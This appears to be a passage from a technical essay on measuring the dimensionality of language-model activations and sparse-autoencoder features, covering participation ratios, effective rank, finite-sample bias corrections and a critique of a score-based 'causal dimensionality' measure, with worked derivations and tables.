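Participation ratios over individual coordinates depend on the basis. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) sums the squared activations of each coordinate in the MLP layers and applies the participation ratio formula to these sums instead of to eigenvalues. This is reasonable for MLP neurons, which are fixed units of the network, but individual coordinates have no special meaning in the residual stream. There, data on the diagonal line through (1, 1) would score 2 by this method, and rotating the data 45 degrees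 onto an axis would lower the score to 1.

### What the selected features contribute

The projected activations include everything the model writes into the subspace, whichever features represent it. To measure only what a selected set S of features adds to the reconstruction, let W_S be the matrix of their decoder directions and z_S the list of their activation values on a token. Their joint contribution is W_S z_S, and its covariance is

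W_S Cov(z_S) W_Sᵀ

The participation ratio of this matrix's eigenvalues measures how many dimensions the contribution varies in. The off-diagonal entries of Cov(z_S) affect this ratio because features that are active together can cancel, as with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) in the earlier example. If both activation values there have variance 1, the ratio depends on their correlation.

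| Correlation of the two activations | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the two features contribute along a single line. If an unselected feature adds an independent variance of 1.44 in the vertical direction, the projected activations have a participation ratio of 2, while the contribution of the selected pair still has a ratio of 1. The first ratio measures how many dimensions of the subspace the model's activations use, while the second measures how many the chosen features use in the reconstruction. For the tiles that Delisle and Tan found, only the ratio for the contribution would show whether dozens of features contribute along one direction.

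The choice of tokens also affects the answer. Suppose the month features are active on a small share q of tokens, where their contribution has mean μ and covariance Σ_c, and contribute nothing elsewhere. Over all tokens, the covariance is

qΣ_c + q(1 − q)μμᵀ

The second term comes from the features switching on and off. If each month vector is a point on a circle of radius 1 plus a shared perpendicular component of length 2, the participation ratio is 2 on month tokens alone. Over all tokens, the contribution varies in three dimensions, but the participation ratio falls to about 1.5 because most of the variance lies along the shared component.

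### One direction with a large variance

The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so one large eigenvalue can hide thousands of small ones. Take 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, with a variance of 1 in every direction except one. If the exceptional direction has a variance of 100, it holds about 4 percent of the total, but the participation ratio falls from 2,304 to

(100 + 2,303)² / (100² + 2,303) ≈ 469

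The two versions of the effective rank fall much less.

| Largest eigenvalue | Share of variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Effective rank (singular values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 2,304 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| 100 | 4.2% | 469 | 1,984 | 2,290 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 11 | 408 | 2,228 |

In the last row, one measure gives 97 percent of the space, while the participation ratio gives 11 dimensions for the same data. Both results are correct, and they differ because the participation ratio gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues. A reader who sees only one number could easily misjudge the other.

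Outliers this large are common in language models. If one direction accounts for a share p of the variance, the participation ratio can't exceed 1/p². In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component accounted for at least 70 percent, which limits the ratio to about 2. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, reached in the final layers. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds.

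Omitting centring can create an artificial outlier, because the average activation then acts as an extra high-variance direction. If the outlier is real, the participation ratio can be reported with and without the dominant component. In the example above, removing that component brings the ratio back to 2,303. The few tokens with extreme activations can also be excluded, but the result then describes only the remaining tokens.

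### Too few samples

A small sample also lowers the participation ratio, because N centred points span at most N − 1 dimensions. Let x₁ to x_N be activations whose true mean is zero. Written in terms of inner products, the ordinary or "naive" estimate is

(Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ)²

Suppose the distribution is isotropic, with a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions. The inner product of a sample with itself then has a square of about d², compared with an average of d for two different samples. As with random decoder directions, the estimate is therefore about

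Nd / (N + d)

With 200 samples and d = 2,304, this is 184. The 200 terms that pair a sample with itself are only 0.5 percent of all terms but make up 92 percent of the denominator.

| Samples | Naive estimate if the truth is 2,304 | Naive estimate if the truth is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 184 | 18.2 |
| 2,304 | 1,152 | 19.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,873 | 20.0 |
| 100,000 | 2,252 | 20.0 |

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives a more general rule, which assumes that the sample vectors have similar lengths. When every coordinate is available, as in a language model, the rule is 1/naive ≈ 1/N + 1/true. (Brain recordings need another term for unrecorded neurons.) The naive estimate is within 10 percent of the true participation ratio once N is at least nine times that ratio.

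The self-pairs cause the bias, so the correction leaves them out. If x and y are independent samples with mean zero and covariance Σ, then

E[‖x‖²‖y‖²] = (tr Σ)²

E[(x · y)²] = tr(Σ²)

The ratio of these two expectations is the true participation ratio, and averaging over pairs of different samples estimates each one without bias. In practice the mean is unknown, and subtracting the sample average would make the samples slightly dependent. Differences between samples avoid this. For four independent samples, let u = x₁ − x₂ and v = x₃ − x₄. The mean cancels in both, each has covariance 2Σ, and

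participation ratio = E[‖u‖²‖v‖²] / E[(u · v)²]

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* corrects the estimator for a limited number of inputs by averaging the numerator and the denominator over every choice of four different samples. Both averages are unbiased, but their ratio still has a small bias, which the paper describes as generally negligible compared with the bias the correction removes.

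The paper tested the estimator on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the 4,096-dimensional activation at the last token of each sentence. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive method greatly underestimated the dimension, although it still showed the dimension generally rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers.

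A simpler correction is to split the samples into two halves and compute a covariance matrix from each. The trace of the product of the two matrices has expected value tr(Σ²), because no sample appears in both. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how to read a model's components from its weights, uses a split-half participation ratio. It reports the ratio alongside every measure of legibility, because a model that has collapsed to a few directions looks easier to interpret.

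Both corrections assume independent samples, but tokens from one document tend to have correlated activations, so the pairs, or the halves, should come from different documents. For a rare feature, the relevant sample size is the number of tokens on which it is active, which may be a few hundred in a million-token corpus.

### Linear and intrinsic dimension

All these measures describe linear dimension. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the set itself. A circle has a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1. The curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, ..., cos 10θ, sin 10θ also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its linear dimension is 20.

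Restricting the data to a small neighbourhood brings the participation ratio closer to the intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for a curve. The participation ratio is 1.37 on half a circle and 1.04 on a 60-degree arc, because a short arc is nearly straight.

TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are locally uniform on a set of intrinsic dimension I, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds any m ≥ 1 with probability m^(−I). The median ratio is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions, and TwoNN estimates I from the observed ratios. Noise can mislead the method because these distances reflect the shape of the noise as well as that of the set. In a synthetic test in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, TwoNN substantially overestimated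 the intrinsic dimension of noisy data, while a corrected participation ratio over small neighbourhoods recovered it.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both kinds of dimension in the residual streams of Pythia models of different sizes, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used the last-token activations from sets of 10,000 short sequences. The TwoNN estimate was on the order of ten and did not grow with the width of the residual stream. The number of principal components needed to explain 99 percent of the variance was on the order of a thousand and grew in proportion to the width.

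The two measures can also move in opposite directions within one model. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which examined how models represent short and long time horizons, found that local intrinsic dimension fell with depth in five of seven models while the effective rank of all activations together rose. Only linear dimension is directly comparable with the rank of a set of decoder directions, because activations with an intrinsic dimension of ten may need more than ten directions to reconstruct them.

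### Attention outputs and dead features

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compared the residual stream with the vectors that attention and MLP layers add to it. They collected 10 million activations of each kind, excluded those with extreme norms, centred the rest, and computed the effective rank from the singular values. Attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the space's dimension, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and residual streams. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, the top 39 percent of the attention output's singular directions were enough to recover 99 percent of the language-modelling performance lost by removing that output. The same recovery for the residual stream took 97 percent of its singular directions.

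Effective ranks for that attention output differed by about one part in 5,000 across five separate samples of 10 million tokens, so sampling error is negligible. Wang and colleagues trace much of the low rank to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, which compresses them further. They suggest that the heads write to overlapping subspaces.

The paper's appendix contains exceptions. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the residual stream had a lower effective rank (990) than the attention output (1,122). The residual stream of Qwen3-8B had an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on computer code. The 90 percent figure therefore holds for many combinations of model and text, but it is not a fixed property of residual streams.

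Wang and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on activations of low effective rank have more dead features, which they define as features that never activate over 10 million tokens. The table gives the share of dead features for SAEs with 32,768 features on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Activations | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
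| Layer 15, attention | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 23, attention | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 7, residual | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, residual | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, residual | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At every L0, the attention SAE has more dead features than the residual SAE at the same layer. Effective rank can't fully explain dead features, because the three residual streams have nearly equal effective ranks, but the share of dead features in their SAEs ranges from 0.3 to 46 percent at an L0 of 32. Raising L0 also revives many features without changing the activations.

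Wang and colleagues tested whether a mismatch between features and activations contributes to dead features by projecting the initial decoder directions onto the top 768 singular directions of the activations before training. In SAEs with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, trained on the layer 15 attention output, this reduced the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4. Without the projection, an auxiliary loss that encourages dead features to activate reduced the number to 55. With a million features, combining the projection with a different optimiser reduced the dead share from 87 percent to below 1 percent.

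These results show that the starting directions affect how many features survive, but Wang and colleagues do not establish the mechanism linking low rank to dead features. The experiment also shows that the number of live features can change while the dimension of the data does not. That number nearly doubled, from 16,624 to 32,764, while the effective rank of the activations remained about 2,500.

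### Three measurements at width 768

Activations from a narrow set of prompts can occupy very few dimensions of the residual stream, even though activations from ordinary text nearly fill it. Dalili and Mahdavi applied PCA to layer 7 activations of GPT-2, whose residual stream has dimension d = 768. They needed 14 components to explain 90 percent of the variance on prompts containing terms about time, and 33 on prompts containing geographical terms.

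Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether activations from ordinary web text have low-dimensional structure within local regions. They divided 120,000 activations into 256 clusters, found 16 principal directions for each cluster, and reconstructed new activations using up to 16 of these local subspaces each. The reconstructions explained 84.0 percent of the variance, compared with 74.5 percent for a single PCA with 256 components. Both methods use at most 256 dimensions per activation, but the local method can use different subspaces for different activations, and together these subspaces may span all 768 dimensions.

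In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models as wide as GPT-2 on web text and computed the participation ratio of the activations' centred covariance at each layer. In the five usable models out of nine, this ratio fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 656 in the middle layer of GPT-2.

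| Model and text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, middle layer, general text | Effective rank from singular values | 656 |
| GPT-2-sized models, middle layers | Participation ratio | about 10 |
| GPT-2, layer 7, prompts about time | Components for 90% of variance | 14 |

Differences in training and in the treatment of outliers may explain part of the gap between the first two rows, but the use of different measures could produce the whole gap. If one direction held about 32 percent of the variance and the other 767 shared the rest equally, the participation ratio would be 10 and the singular-value effective rank about 730. The value in the third row is low mainly because the prompts vary so little.

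Oskin's experiments also show that a participation ratio can change greatly without a visible change in performance. Training every layer to point towards the final prediction reduced the ratio in the earlier part of the network from about 25 to 14, while scores on three standard measures stayed within the normal range. Inserting a fixed rotation between two layers gave models of similar quality with about twice the usual ratio. A low ratio in a trained model is therefore not evidence that the task requires so few dimensions.

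### Eighteen models and 224 prompts

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured participation ratios in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and residual streams of 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. Guda took the activation at the last token of each prompt and removed its component along the direction that the model uses to score the token it is about to predict. Guda then used PCA to divide the rest into three perpendicular parts: D contains the directions of greatest variance between prompts, S those of the next greatest, and F everything else. The table gives averages over five depths for four of the instruction-tuned models.

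| Model | d | D, 224 short-answer prompts | S, same prompts | F, same prompts | D, 96 open-ended prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 17.4 |

The ratio for D did not increase with the width of the residual stream on either set of prompts. F has thousands of dimensions available, but on the short-answer prompts its participation ratio stayed between 33 and 65 in the ten instruction-tuned models. Guda concludes that extra width gives a model more available dimensions without increasing the effective dimension of its activations.

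The sample is small for such a general conclusion. With 224 independent prompts, the naive estimate for isotropic data would be 208 at the narrowest width and 218 at the widest, so the estimate would barely differ between widths if the true dimension were in the thousands. The measured values are well below these limits, so sample size alone doesn't explain why they are low. The 1/N correction raises the largest F value only from 65 to about 91. But the 224 prompts are 14 questions, each in 16 wordings, so they contain fewer than 224 independent samples, and the true bias may be larger.

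The method also partly explains the order of the three parts. Removing the directions of greatest variance flattens the remaining spectrum, which tends to raise its participation ratio. In the earlier example, removing one outlier raised the ratio from 469 to 2,303 in the same way.

Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about width, but they counted the components needed for 99 percent of the variance over 10,000 sequences. That count includes many low-variance directions, which barely affect a participation ratio. With only 224 prompts, the count could not exceed 223. Both results can be correct if wider models add many low-variance directions while most of the variance stays in a few others. Testing this would require computing both measures on the same large and varied sample.

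## Why a participation ratio over feature scores is not a dimension

Sarkar and Deka are right that a causal count of 28,801 does not break the limit of 2,304, because the limit applies to the rank of the subspace the features span, not to the number of features. In Appendix D they say they verified this limit directly with a participation ratio of about 280, which they describe as "a projection onto an orthonormal basis".

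The limit holds for any set of decoder directions, so it needs no verification. The figure of 280 comes from a formula in the same paper that does not measure how many dimensions the causal features span, though that number would still be useful.

### The formula in section 3.5

Sarkar and Deka define the ratio as

κ_PR = (Σ Aᵢ)² / Σ Aᵢ²

where Aᵢ is the attribution score of feature i and the sums run over the features of the SAE. Their table of estimators also gives the source of the value as "Direct from AtP", meaning the attribution patching scores. The formula contains no projection and no basis. Each decoder direction affects only its own feature's score, through its inner product with the gradient, so the angles between decoder directions play no part.

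If v is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, the formula simplifies to m/(1 + v²). The ratio therefore measures how evenly the scores are spread over the features. It ranges from 1, when a single feature has the whole score, to m, when all m features score the same, and m can be far larger than d. In the narrowest SAE, with 16,384 features, a ratio of 280 means that the standard deviation is about 7.6 times the mean.

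According to *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian* (2015), physicists introduced the participation ratio to classify atomic vibrations in disordered lattices, where it indicates roughly how many atoms take part in a vibration. Ecologists use the same formula, as one of the "Hill numbers", to count species weighted by their abundance. In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) list ignoring similarity as one of the shortcomings of Hill numbers, since twenty nearly identical beetle species count for as much as twenty unrelated species.

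Pasarkar and Dieng also prove that similarity can be ignored when different species are completely dissimilar, because the non-zero eigenvalues of the normalised similarity matrix are then exactly the species' shares of the population. For SAE features, the equivalent condition is that all features with non-zero scores are perpendicular to each other, which is impossible for more than 2,304 features in Gemma-2-2B.

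Sarkar and Deka are more cautious in section 3.5 than in the appendix, calling the ratio a heuristic and saying they do not claim as a theorem that it is a lower bound on causal dimensionality. However, they label it a lower bound in their abstract and table. In support, they argue that the ratio cannot exceed the effective rank of the scores treated as probabilities. This is true, but that effective rank is also computed over features and can also reach m. The ratio does have the advantage over the causal count of requiring no threshold.

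### Splitting and the score ratio

Suppose each of the twelve month features has the same attribution score. The score ratio is 12, although the features span a plane. Now replace every feature with r copies that have the same decoder direction and 1/r of the score each. The sum of the scores stays the same, while each Aᵢ² in the denominator becomes

r × (Aᵢ/r)² = Aᵢ²/r

so the ratio is multiplied by r. The copies of a feature need not have scores that add up to the original. As long as every copy gets the same fraction of its original feature's score, that fraction cancels.

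| Features | Score ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months, equal scores | 12 | 2 |
| The same, each split into 200 | 2,400 | 2 |
| Twelve months; January and July 45% of the score each, the others 1% each | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2,304 perpendicular features, one scoring 1,000 times as much as each of the others | 10.9 | 2,304 |

The ratio can therefore be far above or far below the rank. Splitting every feature behind the value of 280 into nine equal parts would raise the ratio to 2,520, more than d, without changing the span. Repeated splitting would eventually reduce a causal count to zero, as the pieces dropped below ε, but the score ratio would keep growing.

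The ratio isn't a lower bound on causal dimensionality either. Suppose the model's output depends on the residual stream along only one direction, so its causal dimensionality is 1. If an SAE has randomly oriented decoder directions and all its features are equally active, each feature's score is proportional to the absolute value of its decoder direction's component along the causal direction. These components are approximately normally distributed, so the ratio is about 2m/π for m features. For 16,384 features, that is about 10,430.

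### A flat ratio across widths

The ratio's stability across SAE widths is a better argument for the value of 280, but it doesn't show that the features span 280 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka report that the ratio stayed flat as m grew 64-fold. If the wider SAEs had split every feature evenly, it would have risen to about 17,900. Perhaps a few hundred features keep most of the total score at every width, and the additional features score very little. The ratio would be the same whether those few hundred features lay in a plane or spanned hundreds of dimensions.

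In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) studied a similar measure, the "number of effective features", which is the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of total activation. They trained SAEs on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, using between half and sixteen times as many features as neurons. As SAE size increased, the measure levelled off when the L1 penalty was 0.1 or more, but with a penalty of 0.01 it was still growing at the largest size. Whether the measure is stable across SAE sizes can therefore depend on the L1 penalty used in training.

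In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, whose output has 512 entries, Bereska and colleagues found 5,600 effective features. (A figure caption gives a peak of 10,000 for the same layer.) They want a count that can exceed the dimension, because they divide it by the number of neurons to measure superposition. They rejected using the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix because the rank would cap the result at the number of neurons, but a measure of dimension must have that cap. They also warn that feature splitting inflates their measure.

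### Scoring the axes of an orthonormal basis

One possible fix is to score the axes of an orthonormal basis instead of the SAE's features, as Appendix D describes. Let G be the Jacobian second-moment matrix, the average of JᵀJ over inputs, where J is the derivative of the output logits with respect to the residual stream. The score of an axis q is qᵀGq, the average squared rate at which the logits change as the stream moves along q. There are d axes, so the participation ratio of their scores can't exceed d, and feature splitting doesn't affect it.

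The participation ratio depends on the basis. Physicists accept this dependence when one basis has a physical meaning. For example, *Inverse Participation Ratios in the XX spin chain* (2016) defines the reciprocal of the ratio relative to a "preferential basis". The residual stream has no such basis, and in a randomly chosen one the ratio is far too high.

If G has r eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, the score of an axis is the squared length of its projection onto an r-dimensional subspace. The scores add up to r in every basis, so the numerator of the ratio is r².

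The denominator requires the average squared score of a random axis. Let u₁ to u_d be the coordinates of a random unit vector. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates doesn't change its distribution, so

E[u₁⁴] = E[((u₁ + u₂)/√2)⁴] = ½E[u₁⁴] + 1.5E[u₁²u₂²]

and therefore E[u₁⁴] = 3E[u₁²u₂²]. The squared coordinates add up to 1. Squaring that sum and averaging gives

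d·E[u₁⁴] + d(d − 1)·E[u₁²u₂²] = 1

so E[u₁²u₂²] = 1/(d(d + 2)). An axis's score is the sum of r squared coordinates, so its average square is

(3r + r(r − 1)) / (d(d + 2)) = r(r + 2) / (d(d + 2))

Adding this up over d axes gives r(r + 2)/(d + 2), and dividing r² by the result gives a participation ratio of about

r(d + 2)/(r + 2)

| True dimension r | Ratio in a random basis, d = 2,304 |
|---|---|
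| 1 | 769 |
| 2 | 1,153 |
| 10 | 1,922 |
| 100 | 2,261 |
| 280 | 2,290 |
| 2,304 | 2,304 |

An effect along a single direction thus scores about 769, and most random bases give a value within a few percent of this. The error is larger without the squaring. If each axis is scored by its average absolute inner product with the gradient, the same effect scores about 2d/π, or 1,467.

If the eigenvalues are unequal, the same formula holds with r replaced by their participation ratio. Since that ratio is at least 1, squared scores in a random basis should give a participation ratio of at least about 769 for any model with d = 2,304. A value of 280 would require a basis already partly aligned with the directions that matter.

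### Why the eigenvectors give the smallest value

Let v₁ to v_d be perpendicular unit eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d. The score of axis qⱼ is

sⱼ = Σₖ (qⱼ · vₖ)² λₖ

The weights (qⱼ · vₖ)² sum to 1 over the eigenvectors for any one axis, and over the axes for any one eigenvector. Each score is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and this averaging makes the scores at least as even as the eigenvalues.

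*An infinite dimensional Schur-Horn theorem and majorization theory* (2007) states the Schur–Horn theorem for finite matrices. Under this theorem, a basis with a given list of scores exists if and only if the scores have the same total as the eigenvalues and, for every k, the sum of the k largest scores is at most the sum of the k largest eigenvalues.

For two lists related in this way, the sum of squares of the scores can't exceed that of the eigenvalues. This follows from the weighted averages, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares:

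sⱼ² ≤ Σₖ (qⱼ · vₖ)² λₖ²

Adding this up over all the axes gives Σsⱼ² ≤ Σλₖ². The totals are equal, so

(Σsⱼ)² / Σsⱼ² ≥ (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

The right-hand side is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues. The two sides are equal only if every axis is an eigenvector, so the eigenbasis gives the smallest value. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) expresses the eigenvalue ratio in terms of matrix entries. The denominator of that ratio is the sum of the squares of all the entries, while the ratio over axis scores includes only the squares of the diagonal entries. The two denominators are equal only in the eigenbasis, where every off-diagonal entry is zero.

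For an effect in a plane with eigenvalues 9 and 1, turning the axes away from the eigenvectors changes the scores as follows.

| Rotation of the axes | Scores | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9, 1 | 1.22 |
| 30° | 7, 3 | 1.72 |
| 45° | 5, 5 | 2 |

The theorem also gives the largest possible ratio, which is d. A list of d equal scores always satisfies both conditions, so some orthonormal basis attains this ratio. Rotating gradually from the eigenbasis to that basis passes through every ratio in between. The participation ratio of a one-dimensional effect in Gemma-2-2B can therefore be anything from 1 to 2,304, depending on the basis.

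Even if the value of 280 had come from the axes of an orthonormal basis, it would only be an upper bound on the participation ratio of the eigenvalues. It would not bound the rank, because a full-rank matrix can have a participation ratio close to 1.

### Weighting decoder directions by their scores

The scores can still contribute to a measure of dimension if the calculation includes the angles between features. One procedure is:

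1. Divide each attribution score by the total, so that feature i has a share pᵢ.
2. Scale each decoder direction to length √pᵢ and make these vectors the columns of a matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's singular values and square them. The results are eigenvalues that add up to 1.
4. Compute the participation ratio of these eigenvalues, and report it with the full spectrum and the numerical rank.
5. Shuffle the scores among the features and repeat the calculation, as a baseline.

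If θᵢⱼ is the angle between the decoder directions of features i and j, the result of step 4 equals

1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼ cos²θᵢⱼ

Sarkar and Deka's ratio keeps only the i = j terms of this expression. The other terms are never negative, so including them can only lower the result, and the full expression can't exceed d. For the twelve months with equal scores, the full expression gives 2. It still gives 2 if the months are split into identical copies, because the copies' shares add up to the original share. It therefore satisfies an axiom that Pasarkar and Dieng list for diversity measures, that merging two identical species should change nothing.

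For an SAE with a score ratio of 280, this procedure would give at most 280. It would give about 250 if the decoder directions were random and unrelated to the scores. A much lower value would show that either the score or the whole dictionary is concentrated in a smaller part of the residual stream. The shuffled baseline would help distinguish these two cases.

This procedure measures the spread of an SAE's scored directions, so the result still depends on which directions the SAE learned. The dimension of the model's own sensitivity depends on the eigenvalues of G, which don't involve an SAE. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) makes a similar calculation in neuroscience. It fits a low-rank linear map that predicts one neural population's activity from another's, then computes the participation ratio from the eigenvalues of the predicted activity's covariance. A map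 of rank 10 can have a ratio close to 2 if two dimensions account for most of the variance in the predicted activity.

### Uses of a score-based ratio

Attribution scores are useful for choosing which features to intervene on. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested them on four pairs of models and SAEs. When removing a single feature had a non-zero effect, the gradient predicted the sign of that effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a linear probe. Feature sets selected by attribution also had larger average effects on new prompts than sets selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

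The participation ratio of the scores summarises how concentrated the estimated effect is among the features of one SAE, but it does not determine how many features an analyst must examine to cover most of that effect. If 280 features share the total score equally, 252 of them hold 90 percent. The ratio is almost the same if 70 features share half the score equally and the other 16,314 share the rest equally, but reaching 90 percent then takes about 13,000 features. Reporting the share held by the k highest-scoring features, for several values of k, shows this difference directly. Liu and Deng report such shares, along with entropy and the Gini coefficient, for the effects of a feature on the words in a model's vocabulary. They use all three to measure concentration, which may indicate how clear a feature's meaning is.

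Comparisons are more reliable than single values if the SAEs have the same width and training settings. Bereska and colleagues recommend their own measure mainly for such comparisons, because changing the settings shifts all the results. They found that, with SAE settings fixed, dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. An analyst could also compute the score ratio of one SAE on two collections of text. A lower ratio on one collection would mean that fewer features account for most of the estimated effect, whether or not those features span fewer dimensions.

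## Measuring the dimension that affects the model's output

The derivative of the model's output with respect to the residual stream shows which directions in the stream affect that output, which neither the span of the decoder directions nor the spread of the activations can show. Let h be the residual stream at one token, and let y be the logits, the scores the model gives each token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. The Jacobian J = ∂y/∂h has a row for each logit and a column for each of the stream's d dimensions. Moving the stream a short distance δ along a unit vector v changes the logits by about δJv.

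J differs from input to input, so Sarkar and Deka average JᵀJ over a body of text:

G = E[JᵀJ]

G is the same Jacobian second-moment matrix that gave the axis scores earlier. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular axes ranked by sensitivity, which is the average squared change in the logits per unit of movement along an axis. **Causal dimensionality** is the effective rank of G, computed from its eigenvalues. It can't exceed the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which is at most d because G is a d-by-d matrix.

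Sarkar and Deka bound the rank of G by the smaller of d and the vocabulary size. But the rank can exceed the vocabulary size, because a model with one logit could respond to one direction on some inputs and to a perpendicular direction on others, which would give G a rank of 2. This doesn't change the bound for Gemma-2-2B, which has 256,000 logits and 2,304 dimensions.

In a more important step of their theory, they argue that the causal count converges to the number of eigenvalues of G above some threshold, and that this number is at most the causal dimensionality when the spectrum is uneven. But if one eigenvalue is 100 and 99 others are 1, all 100 eigenvalues exceed a threshold of 0.5, while the effective rank is about 20. A width sweep could therefore overestimate causal dimensionality even if it converged as they describe.

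### Variance without effect, and effect without variance

Adding the same number to all 768 coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream doesn't change the model's output, because every attention and MLP layer, and the final step that produces the logits, begins by subtracting the coordinates' average. The direction (1, 1, …, 1) can therefore carry any amount of variance without affecting the output. G's eigenvalue along this direction is zero, so GPT-2's causal dimensionality is at most 767.

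The reverse happens when the later layers are sensitive to a direction along which the activations vary little. In the example below, the three directions are perpendicular eigenvectors of both the covariance matrix and G.

| Direction | Variance of activations | Squared sensitivity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 1.02 | 2 |

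Almost all of the covariance is along a, and almost all of the sensitivity is along b. The product of the variance and sensitivity along each direction estimates how much ordinary variation along it changes the logits, and b and c matter equally by this estimate. When G and the activation covariance Σ have different eigenvectors, the corresponding matrix is Σ^½GΣ^½. This weighted matrix is suited to studying what normally affects the output, while G is suited to studying what an intervention could change.

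Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that adding a vector from the null space of J (the directions v for which Jv = 0) to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged to first order, so behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector. But they estimate the size of the null space from the covariance of the activations, and the model doesn't necessarily ignore directions with little variance.

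They also added random unit vectors, perpendicular to the steering vector, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The average effect sizes were small, between 0.08 and 0.29 standard deviations. This is weak evidence for a large null space, because a typical direction can have little effect even if G has full rank. If only 400 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions affected its output, a random vector would still have about 10 percent of its squared length in those dimensions.

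### The cost of an exact Jacobian

Sarkar and Deka write that computing G exactly takes d backward passes per input, about 2,300 for Gemma-2-2B. They call this "intractable at scale" and use attribution patching instead. Their count is right for a full Jacobian J. Each backward pass gives the gradient of one number, and d passes are enough because the logits are a fixed function of the model's final d-dimensional vector.

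Whether this is tractable depends on how much computation each backward pass takes. Sarkar and Deka measured effects at the last token of 200 prompts. A token's residual stream can affect only that token and later ones, so the last token's stream affects only its own logits, and each backward pass covers one token in the 13 layers after layer 12. With 2,304 passes per prompt, the total is 200 × 2,304 × 13, or about 6 million single-token passes through a layer.

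In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) did a considerably larger computation than this, finding exact layer-to-layer Jacobians for 1,000 inputs at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. With d = 4,096, that is about 131 million single-token passes through larger layers. Their passes were simpler because each layer received one token without its context, but computing an exact G for 200 prompts still looks feasible.

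### Random probes

Estimating G doesn't require any exact Jacobians. The method is as follows:

1. Run the model on an input.
2. Choose a random vector u with one entry per logit, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
3. Run one backward pass from the single number uᵀy. The result is the vector g = Jᵀu, which has d entries.
4. Repeat with new inputs and new random vectors, and average the outer products ggᵀ.

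The average is right because the entries of u are independent with mean zero and variance one, so E[uuᵀ] is the identity matrix I and

E[ggᵀ] = E[Jᵀuuᵀ J] = E[JᵀIJ] = G

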